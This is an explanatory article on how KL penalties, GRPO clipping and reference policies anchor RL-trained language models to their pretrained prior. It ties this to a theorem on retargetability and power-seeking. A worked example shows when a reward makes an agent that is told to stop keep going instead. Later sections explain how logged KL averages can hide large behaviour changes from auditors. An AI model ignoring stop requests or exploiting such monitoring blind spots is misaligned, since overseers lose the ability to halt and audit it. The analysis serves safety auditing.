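# Practices that weaken the pretrained anchor in large-scale reinforcement learning of language models

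## The pretrained prior, the KL penalty and retargetability

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting network can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Post-training then turns this network into something people can use. A growing part of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces responses, a person or a program scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters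 to make high-scoring responses more probable.

RL on a language model starts from what the model learned in pretraining, rather than from random behaviour as in a classic RL problem such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. The older recipes subtracted a penalty from the reward as the model moved away from that starting point. Many newer recipes for reasoning models omit this penalty. Whether this matters for safety depends partly on a theorem from Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which relates how easily a change of reward redirects a training process to how often that process produces power-seeking agents.

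### Responses as actions

In RL, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to every action available in a situation. For a language model the situation is a prompt $x$, the action is a response $y$, and the policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ is simply the model, seen as a distribution over responses. Since the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

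$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

As Lambert explains, the usual set-up scores the complete response once rather than treating each token as a separate action. It applies no discount to later tokens and draws the next prompt from a dataset regardless of what the model wrote, so an episode is one prompt and one response. Agents that call tools and read the results over many turns need a longer horizon, but the same notation works if $y$ stands for the whole interaction.

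In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict human judgements about which of two responses is better. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a program that checks the response, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or running unit tests on code.

The pretrained prior is the model's distribution over responses before RL begins. Nearly all of its probability is on a tiny fraction of the strings that could follow a prompt, the plausible ones. The pretrained anchor is whatever keeps the trained policy near that prior. It may be an explicit penalty or a side effect of how training works. For example, RL can only reinforce responses the model produces.

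Most pipelines apply supervised fine-tuning on example answers before RL, so RL starts from the fine-tuned checkpoint, and the KL penalty usually measures distance from that checkpoint rather than from the pretrained model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning models, describes an exception called R1-Zero, which the company trained by running RL directly on the pretrained model.

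### KL divergence

To penalise movement one needs a measure of it. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same responses is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt admits only two responses, "yes" and "no", and the prior $Q$ gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. After some training the policy $P$ gives each 0.5. Then

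$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx-0.29+0.80=0.51\text{ nats}.$$

Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.37, so KL divergence is not symmetric. It is therefore not a distance in the mathematical sense, though people in the field call it "KL distance".

If training goes further and the policy always answers "no", the divergence from the prior is $\ln(1/0.1)$, or 2.3 nats. More generally, if the policy puts all its probability on a response that had probability $q$ under the prior, the divergence is $\ln(1/q)$, which is 6.9 nats for a one-in-a-thousand response and 13.8 for one in a million. Because the divergence grows slowly as the response gets rarer, a small number of nats can reflect a complete change of behaviour.

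RL recipes nearly always compute the KL divergence with the trained policy first and the starting point second. This is partly for convenience, because the divergence is then an average over the trained policy's own responses and needs only samples from the model and their log-probabilities under the two networks. This order also makes the divergence large when the trained policy puts probability where the starting point had almost none, but fairly small when existing behaviour disappears. The always-"no" policy never gives a response that the prior gave 90% of the time, yet its divergence is only 2.3 nats, whereas in the opposite order it would be infinite.

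### The KL-penalised objective

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, gives the standard RLHF objective, which in the present notation is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, $r$ is the reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen model from which the penalty measures distance. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much additional reward is needed to offset each nat of movement away from the reference policy.

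Return to the prompt with two responses and let "no" earn reward 1 and "yes" earn 0. The reference policy itself scores 0.1. With $\beta=1$, the even split scores $0.5-0.51\approx-0.01$ and the always-"no" policy scores $1-2.3=-1.3$, so both are worse than staying put. With $\beta=0.1$ the same two policies score 0.45 and 0.77, and going nearly all the way is worth it. The reward is identical in the two cases. (The exact optimum has a closed form, in which the reference policy's probabilities are multiplied by an exponential of the reward.)

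The penalty predates large language models. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, credits Jaques and colleagues (2019) with regularising training with a copy of the initial model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) then applied the penalty to pretrained language models, with either a constant $\beta$ or one that the algorithm adjusted to hit a target divergence. The researchers used the penalty to keep the policy's outputs varied and within the range where the reward model is valid. In tasks where the model had to continue a text in a given style, the penalty was also part of the task, because human raters judged only style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

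The concern about the reward model's range was well founded. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained a series of summarisation policies under KL penalties of different strengths and asked people to compare the summaries with reference ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's judgements.

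*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) varied the KL penalty and used a separate "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a stronger penalty did not raise it at a given distance. A stronger penalty made the score level off earlier, much as stopping the run sooner would. The paper warns that this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. If it holds more widely, the penalty coefficient $\beta$ mainly sets how far the policy moves.

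### GRPO, and two kinds of limit

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is an RL algorithm in wide use for reasoning models. For each prompt $x$ it samples a group of $G$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ and maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right],$$

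$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

This is the response-level form in *DeepSeek-R1*; the original GRPO objective takes the ratio token by token and averages. It involves three policies that are easy to confuse. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the recent copy that generated the current batch of responses, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy.

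$A_i$ is the group-relative advantage, which measures how much better a response did than the others to the same prompt. If 4 of 16 responses are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the reward term gives no signal.

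Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, multiplying every reward by ten does not change the advantages. The KL penalty is outside this normalisation, so a given $\beta$ in a GRPO configuration file does not set the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence as the same $\beta$ in the RLHF objective above.

The clip comes from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO uses it because developers often take several gradient steps on one batch of responses, and the policy drifts away from the one that generated them. At the first step, the ratio $\rho_i$ equals 1. If later steps raise it above $1+\varepsilon$ for a response with positive advantage, the objective becomes constant and that response no longer contributes to the gradient. The same happens to a response with negative advantage once its ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. In all other cases,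 the response contributes to the gradient as usual.

With each new batch, the current policy becomes the new $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ and every ratio starts again from 1, so the clip limits each step but not the total change over many steps. If $\varepsilon=0.2$, a response can gain 20% in probability with every batch without crossing the clip boundary. After 50 batches it is about 9,100 times as probable as at the start. If it began at one in ten thousand, the policy now produces it about nine times in ten, and the divergence from the starting policy on that prompt is roughly 8 nats. The $\beta$ term penalizes this divergence because it compares the policy with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at every update, however small the individual steps were. It therefore limits the total change, as long as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stays fixed.

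*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that PPO's limit on the step size also makes the distance from the initial policy grow much more slowly. But it doesn't cap that distance, and in many runs the clip hardly operates. Lambert points out that developers often take a single gradient step per batch, in which case the ratio is always 1 and clipping never occurs. Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, used four steps per batch for the smaller models and one for the largest, while DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, uses sixteen. DeepSeek used $\varepsilon=10$ in the first RL stage of R1, which lets a ratio rise to 11 before the clip applies and puts the lower boundary at −9, which no ratio of probabilities can reach. The company reports that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, and that a high one risks instability.

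The algorithms also apply the penalty in different places. PPO implementations for language models usually subtract it from the reward, token by token. GRPO puts it directly in the loss, which according to *DeepSeekMath* avoids complicating the advantage calculation. *DeepSeek-R1* adds another reason: a penalty that accumulates over tokens may discourage the long responses that extended reasoning needs. To estimate the divergence, GRPO computes $u-\ln u-1$ for each sampled response, where $u=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. Unlike the plain log-ratio, this estimate is never negative on a single sample. In the earlier example with the even split, it is 0.21 for "yes" and 0.81 for "no", which average to the same 0.51 nats.

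### Retargetability

Everything so far concerns distance. A safety argument also depends on whether a different reward would have led to a different outcome. Turner and Tadepalli make this question precise, starting with Pac-Man.

Pac-Man stands next to a ghost. If he goes one way he dies at once; if he goes the other he survives and can end the game at a cherry or at an apple. Let $A$ be the set containing only death and $B$ the set containing the cherry and the apple. Some procedure decides where he ends up, and it takes a parameter $\theta$ as input. In this example $\theta$ is a utility function, three numbers that give the worth of the three endings. Write $p(X\mid\theta)$ for the probability that the outcome lies in the set $X$. A permutation $\phi$ rearranges which ending gets which number, and the orbit of $\theta$ is the set of all its rearrangements. The numbers 10, 5 and 0 have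 an orbit of six:

| Utility of death | Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | A utility maximiser ends at | The "stubborn" rule ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | death |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | death |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | death |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | death |

A procedure is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if a single permutation $\phi$ reverses every choice of $A$, so that $p(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<p(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta)$ for every $\theta$ with $p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)$. The maximiser is retargetable because, whenever death has the highest utility, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry sends Pac-Man to the cherry. Their second rule, "stubborn", always picks death regardless of $\theta$, so no permutation changes its choice and it is not retargetable.

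The $n$-fold version asks for $n$ permutations in each orbit instead of one. Each of them must turn every parameter that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$. The rearranged parameters must be allowed inputs. And two different permutations must never lead to the same parameter, even when they start from different ones. The theorem is then that in every orbit

$$\big|\{\theta':p(B\mid\theta')>p(A\mid\theta')\}\big|\;\ge\;n\,\big|\{\theta':p(B\mid\theta')<p(A\mid\theta')\}\big|.$$

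The proof is a counting argument. Within an orbit, each of the $n$ permutations turns the set of parameters that favour $A$ into an equally large set that favours $B$, and the last condition keeps these $n$ new sets from overlapping. In the table, two rows lead the maximiser to death. Swapping death with the cherry turns them into the two cherry rows, and swapping death with the apple turns them into the two apple rows. So $n=2$, and four rows favour survival while two favour death.

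Pac-Man can reach the larger set only by staying alive, which is the connection with power. Generally, an agent with more options open can bring about more outcomes, so a retargetable procedure tends to keep options open under most rearrangements of its parameter. The procedure need not be a good optimiser. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same tendency for agents that minimise utility, agents that accept anything above a threshold, and every rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided that $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$ in a suitable sense.

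The formal definition of retargetability is broader than the word suggests. A rule that picks one of the three endings at random ignores $\theta$, and so does a rule that always picks the cherry, yet both are trivially retargetable from $A$ to $B$ because they never favour $A$. A rule that ignores the reward therefore falls outside the theorem only if it favours $A$, as the stubborn rule does.

For trained systems, retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. The process turns a reward function into a policy (strictly, a distribution over policies, since training involves chance). A policy seeks power, in their sense, when its actions lead to states from which an agent could do well under a wide range of reward functions. An auditor can look for power-seeking in a single checkpoint, but to judge retargetability they have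 to ask what the same recipe would have produced from a rearranged reward.

In the theorem, "most" refers to a count over an orbit, but developers do not pick their rewards at random from an orbit. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that anyone will build a power-seeking system, and that retargetability over immediate actions seems less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes. They also caution that a trained policy need not have the reward as its goal. They expect better RL methods to be more retargetable, and illustrate this with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, but acknowledge that this expectation is speculative.

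In a language model's RL run, $\theta$ is the reward, and the procedure is everything else in the recipe: the starting weights, $\beta$, the reference policy, the clip and the number of steps. Rules that depend only on expected utility treat outcomes alike apart from their utility, but a pretrained model produces some responses constantly and others almost never. With a strong enough anchor to the pretrained model, RL could behave much like the stubborn rule, and the trained policy would do roughly what the pretrained model already did, however developers rearranged the reward. Where the pretrained model's habits are harmless, this is a kind of accidental safety. Lambert reports that many adaptations of RLHF code for reasoning now switch the KL penalty off entirely, which raises the question of what happens to the stubbornness when the anchor is loosened.

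## When a prior stops reward from choosing the outcome

Under the KL-penalised objective, a specific value of β separates runs where the pretrained model's tendencies determine the outcome from runs where the reward does. To calculate this value, we assume that the pretrained prior $\pi_0$ is also the reference policy for the whole run.

### The closed-form optimum

For a single prompt, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is

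$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Each response starts with its prior probability and gains a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by $Z$ makes the results sum to 1. The proof, which Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives in a few lines, gathers the two terms of the objective into one sum:

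$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big]=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta\ln Z$ is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. In the earlier two-response example, where the reference policy answered "no" 10% of the time and only "no" earned a reward, the best policy answers "no" 23% of the time at β = 1 and 99.96% of the time at β = 0.1.

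*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reads the formula as Bayes' rule, in which $\pi_0$ is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, $\pi^*$ is the posterior and β sets the weight of the evidence. The paper also points out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses, however the prior ranked them.

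### The switching condition

Call a set of responses an outcome if they all lead to the same result and earn the same reward. Its prior probability is the sum over its responses, and the formula applies to outcomes just as it does to single responses. Dividing the formula for outcome $B$ by the formula for outcome $A$ cancels $Z$:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)}=\ln\frac{\pi_0(B)}{\pi_0(A)}+\frac{r(B)-r(A)}{\beta}.$$

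So an outcome $B$ that was less likely than $A$ becomes more likely exactly when

$$\frac{r(B)-r(A)}{\beta}>\ln\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}.$$

For training to make the higher-reward outcome the more likely one, the reward gap divided by the KL coefficient β has to exceed the log of the prior odds favouring the lower-reward outcome. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, checked this on an artificial problem with 100 possible tokens and two high-reward regions. The regions had rewards of 1.0 and 0.75, but the reference policy favoured the lower-reward region by about 6.7 to 1. The log of those odds is 1.9, so the preference should flip at β = 0.25/1.9 ≈ 0.13. In their training runs, it flipped between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

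Only the ratio of reward to β enters the condition, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β means little until one knows the range of the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. There a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, roughly $10^{43}$. (These figures are for the plain objective, not for GRPO with its rescaled rewards.)

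When two outcomes earn the same reward, the left side of the condition is zero, and no positive β can make the rarer outcome the more likely one. This is usual in RLVR, where every correct answer earns 1. A program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to two ways of reaching it, so the optimal policy keeps the prior odds between them. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the prior restricted to correct responses. At exactly β = 0, the objective no longer favors that policy, because every distribution over correct responses scores the same.

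### Stopping when asked

Suppose an AI agent is halfway through a task when it is told to stop. In outcome A, it stops. B1 and B2 are two ways of continuing, and B is the set of both. The prior assigns a probability of 0.98 to A and 0.01 each to B1 and B2. One outcome earns reward 1 and the others earn 0, so the orbit contains three reward functions, one for each outcome that could earn the 1.

With β = 0.5, the reward multiplies an outcome's weight by $e^2\approx7.4$. If B1 is rewarded, the three weights become 0.98, 0.074 and 0.01, which sum to 1.064, so A's probability is still 0.98/1.064 ≈ 0.92. With β = 0.2, the factor is $e^5\approx148$, the weights become 0.98, 1.484 and 0.01, and A's probability falls to 0.40.

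| Outcome with reward 1 | A at β = 0.5 | B at β = 0.5 | A at β = 0.2 | B at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| B1 | 0.921 | 0.079 | 0.396 | 0.604 |
| B2 | 0.921 | 0.079 | 0.396 | 0.604 |

At β = 0.5 all three rewards leave A likelier than B. The process behaves like the stubborn rule, and the theorem of Turner and Tadepalli does not apply to it. At β = 0.2 two of the three rewards favour B and one favours A, the same two-to-one split as for the utility maximiser in Pac-Man. The switch comes where the weight of A equals the combined weight of B1 and B2:

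$$0.98=0.01\,e^{1/\beta}+0.01\quad\Rightarrow\quad e^{1/\beta}=97\quad\Rightarrow\quad\beta=\frac{1}{\ln 97}\approx0.219.$$

Comparing A with B1 alone gives 0.218. The small difference is the contribution of B2.

The lopsided prior, not the softness of the choice, blocks the reward here. With a uniform prior, the closed form becomes what Turner and Tadepalli call Boltzmann-rational choice, with β as the temperature, and their result for rules based on expected utility covers this rule at every temperature. If the prior in the example gave each outcome a probability of one third, then at β = 0.5 outcome A would have probability 0.79 when rewarded and 0.11 otherwise, so two of the three rewards would favour B. Their result for quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, also assumes a uniform base.

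In the first row of the table, the developer rewards stopping, and the model stops at least 99.7% of the time under either β. At β = 0.2, the model is only 0.02 nats from the prior. An auditor would have to move the reward to B1 or B2 to discover that the weaker penalty has made the process retargetable.

### What it costs to reach an outcome

With the reward on B1, weakening the penalty has little effect at first and then a large one:

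| β | Probability of A | Probability of B1 | Divergence from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.963 | 0.027 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.921 | 0.069 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.771 | 0.221 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.396 | 0.600 | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 4.56 |
| towards 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.61 |

For a reward of 0 or 1, Dymetman gives the divergence in terms of two numbers, the prior probability $q$ of the rewarded outcome and its probability $\mu$ after training:

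$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mu\ln\frac{\mu}{q}+(1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-q}.$$

As $\mu$ approaches 1, this divergence approaches $\ln(1/q)$, the same as for a single response, which is $\ln 100\approx4.6$ nats for B1. An outcome usually contains many responses, and the divergence is this small only if the policy keeps their relative proportions. Suppose B1 consists of a thousand equally likely phrasings. Always choosing B1 while keeping the phrasings equally likely still gives a divergence of 4.6 nats, whereas always choosing one particular phrasing gives $\ln 100{,}000\approx11.5$ nats. Much of a large divergence may therefore come from a narrower choice of words rather than a change in which outcome the policy brings about.

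For safety, it matters more that a large change in behavior can add little KL divergence. Switching completely from stopping to carrying on adds 4.6 nats over the whole response. In a 500-token response, that is less than 0.01 nats per token, which could easily go unnoticed in a log that reports per-token averages.

The closed form also limits how much reward can change an outcome's probability. With rewards between 0 and 1, no outcome can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the prior, which is 7.4 times at β = 0.5 and 148 times at β = 0.2. An outcome with prior probability zero stays at zero. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows more generally that the optimal policy gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference policy, and that the ratio between the two policies' probabilities is bounded. Neither limit holds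 for RL without the penalty.

Exact zeros are rare in practice, because a language model's output layer normally gives every token some probability. But an outcome too rare for the run to sample has the same effect. If an outcome has prior probability one in a billion and is the only one that earns the reward, then at β = 0.04 the factor is $e^{25}$ and the best policy chooses that outcome 98.6% of the time. Yet a run that draws a million responses from the prior has about a 0.1% chance of sampling it even once, and a reward that no sample earns cannot change the weights. Turner and Tadepalli make the same observation about *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards outside the first room don't affect what an agent learns if it never leaves that room. So weakening the penalty is sometimes not enough, and what the policy samples during training can matter as much as β.

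### Where the calculation is too simple

Real training does not find the exact optimum. The proof above also shows that a policy's shortfall from the best possible score equals β times its divergence from $\pi^*$. A run that gets within 0.01 of the best score is at most 0.05 nats from $\pi^*$ when β = 0.2, but it could be 10 nats away when β = 0.001. The weaker the penalty, the less a developer can infer from the closed form about the policy a run will produce.

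Dymetman shows this on a problem small enough for exact computation. Sequences are three tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of three, and earn a reward of 1 if the first and last tokens match. Nine sequences qualify, and the closed-form optimum would keep all nine in their prior proportions. But in the trained model, the last token could depend only on the token before it. At β = 0.2 the model assigned 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, and at β = 0.1 it assigned 97% to just one of them. At small β, gradient training from the base model also collapsed with a model flexible enough to represent the optimum.

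Something similar happens in language models. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model to output 1 or 2 at random, and gave it the same reward for either. In all but one of the standard runs, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which it had favored before training. The prior explains why the answer was usually 1, but the optimal policy would still have produced some 2s. When the researchers adjusted the reward by β times the log of the prior odds, as the switching condition prescribes, the model produced 1 and 2 about equally often in many runs. The condition therefore helps predict which way a reward will push the model, though the final probabilities are often more extreme than the formula predicts.

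The example also treats the whole response as one decision, which is harmless for ordinary text because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the closed form for complete sequences of actions in any environment without randomness. An agent whose tools return unpredictable results can reweight only its own actions, not the tools' replies. For choices made step by step, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a version of the formula that replaces the reward with a value for the text so far. This value averages over the reference policy's possible continuations, so the prior influences each step in two ways, through the action itself and through the later actions needed for it to lead to reward.

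The negative log probabilities of successive steps add up. If an outcome needs ten separate steps that each have a 10% chance under the prior, its prior probability is $10^{-10}$, or 23 nats. For a reward gap of 1 to outweigh that, β has to fall below about 0.043. But if one 10% step makes each of the nine others 90% likely, the total is only 3.3 nats. The prior probability of a long course of action therefore depends heavily on whether the model tends to continue what it has started. Repeated rounds of training also make unlikely outcomes easier to reach. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ rounds of the calculation, each starting from the previous optimum, equal one round at β/$k$.

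Finally, the example assumes a known list of outcomes with known prior probabilities, which an auditor would have to estimate by sampling. If 300 samples from the pretrained model contain no case of carrying on, its probability could still be as high as 1%, or it could be one in a million. The condition depends on the logarithm of this probability, so that ten-thousandfold difference only lowers the value of β below which a reward gap of 1 outweighs the prior from about 0.22 to 0.07.

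## Measuring how far a trained policy has moved

Most RL runs log a number labelled "KL", and an auditor first has to find out what it measures. The same trained policy can have a KL of 5, 0.005 or zero, depending on the baseline, the direction, the unit and the prompts.

### Distance from which model

A KL figure can give the distance from the pretrained model, from the fine-tuned checkpoint where RL began, or from the current reference policy. Distance from the pretrained model reflects all of post-training, while distance from the fine-tuned checkpoint isolates the effect of RL. Training code usually logs the distance from the current reference, which becomes misleading once developers replace that reference.

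In the earlier example of a prompt with two responses, the original model answers "no" 10% of the time. A first phase of RL raises this rate to 50%. The developers then make the current policy the new reference, and a second phase raises the rate to 90%.

| Moment | Probability of "no" | KL from current reference | KL from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| End of phase 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
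| Just after the reset | 0.5 | 0 | 0.51 |
| End of phase 2 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 1.76 |

Resetting the reference changes no weights, but the logged KL drops from 0.51 to zero. Adding the KL from each phase also understates the total, since 0.51 + 0.37 is only half of the policy's KL of 1.76 from the original checkpoint. Keeping that checkpoint and scoring the policy's responses under it solves the problem.

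Some logs contain another KL, between the policy that generated a batch and the policy now in training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a later model, uses this KL to discard below-average responses that the current policy has moved too far from. This KL can stay near zero throughout a run no matter how far the policy moves from its starting point, for the same reason that the clip doesn't limit total change.

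A training run can measure KL from the reference model without penalising it. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows a GRPO run on the open model OLMo-2-7B that set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0 but still logged the KL. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed, while the KL rose and then fluctuated. If a recipe keeps no reference model, an auditor with the checkpoints can compute the KL afterwards.

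### Which direction

The usual $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which papers call reverse KL, is only weakly sensitive to lost behaviour, as the always-"no" policy showed. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the original model's responses. If RL raises the frequency of a behaviour from one response in a million to one in ten, the reverse KL is 1.06 nats and the forward KL is 0.11. If the behaviour had started out even rarer, the reverse KL would be larger, but the forward KL would stay at 0.11 because the original model's samples almost never contain the behaviour.

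For a behaviour that falls from one in ten to one in a million, the two values swap, so forward KL is the better detector of a lost habit, such as refusing certain requests. With both checkpoints at hand an auditor can sample from each and compute both. (Lambert notes that a study of KL as a predictor of forgetting, by Shenfeld and colleagues, used the forward direction.)

### Per token or per response

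The KL of a whole response is the expected sum of the KLs at each token, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

A 1,000-token response with an average KL of 0.005 nats per token has a total KL of 5 nats. Lambert's sample code sums the per-token KL over the response, whereas GRPO averages it, so the KL logged for the same run can differ by a factor of a thousand.

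KL per token can fall even as the policy moves further from the reference model, because RL can lengthen responses. If responses grow from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens while the KL per response rises from 5 to 8 nats, the KL per token falls from 0.005 to 0.002 nats.

The per-token average also doesn't show where in the response the change occurred. Nearly all of the 5 nats might come from the single token where the model starts to refuse or comply, or from small changes of wording throughout. Plotting KL by token position helps distinguish these cases.

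### Which prompts, and which tokens

KL is also an average over prompts. If the policy has moved 5 nats on 1% of prompts and 0.01 nats on the rest, the average is about 0.06 nats. A training log covers only the training prompts. A model trained on mathematics may have moved a lot on mathematics prompts and very little on requests for help with a crime, or the other way round, so it makes sense to report KL separately for the trained task, unrelated tasks and safety prompts.

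In an agent run, the transcript mixes the model's tokens with text from tools, such as web pages and error messages. The probability of the whole interaction is the product of the model's token probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its factors cancel in the ratio between the two policies. The KL calculation should therefore leave out the tool tokens but keep them in the context when scoring the model's tokens. Scoring the tool tokens would measure how differently the two networks predict a web page. It would also dilute the average. For example, 5 nats over 1,000 model tokens is 0.005 per token, but including 9,000 tool tokens that add little KL lowers the average to about 0.0005.

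### Three estimators

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training code estimates KL from samples. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that much of the field still follows, compares three estimators. With $u=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a response or token $y$ drawn from $\pi$, they are

$$k_1=-\ln u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\ln u.$$

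The estimator $k_1$ is the log-ratio itself, and its average is exactly the KL. The estimator $k_2$ usually has less spread, but its average is slightly wrong. GRPO uses $k_3$, which adds $u-1$ to $k_1$. This term averages zero over samples from $\pi$, so $k_3$ has the correct mean and usually less spread than $k_1$.

For the two-response prompt, with the reference at 0.9 "yes" and 0.1 "no" and the policy at an even split, the true KL is 0.51 and its derivative with respect to the probability of "no" is 2.20. The estimators give:

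| Estimator | Value for "yes" | Value for "no" | Average | Standard deviation | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 2.20 |
| $k_3$ | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 1.60 |

The difference in spread matters most when the policies are close. Schulman tried two normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005, and the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for $k_3$. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would take 40,000 independent samples with $k_1$ and about 200 with $k_3$. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes another way to reduce the noise, a Rao–Blackwellized estimator. At each position, it computes an exact sum over the vocabulary instead of using only the sampled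 token.

### A correct value with the wrong gradient

The last column of the table covers the use of these estimators in training. A change in the policy's parameters affects the KL by changing both how often the policy gives each response and the log-ratio of each response. If developers put an estimator in the loss and differentiate it, they capture only the change in the log-ratio. Tang and Munos show that for $k_1$ the resulting gradient averages zero, so the penalty only adds noise. $k_2$ gives the right gradient even though it is a biased estimate of the KL. $k_3$ gives the gradient of the forward KL, whereas developers intend to penalize the reverse KL.

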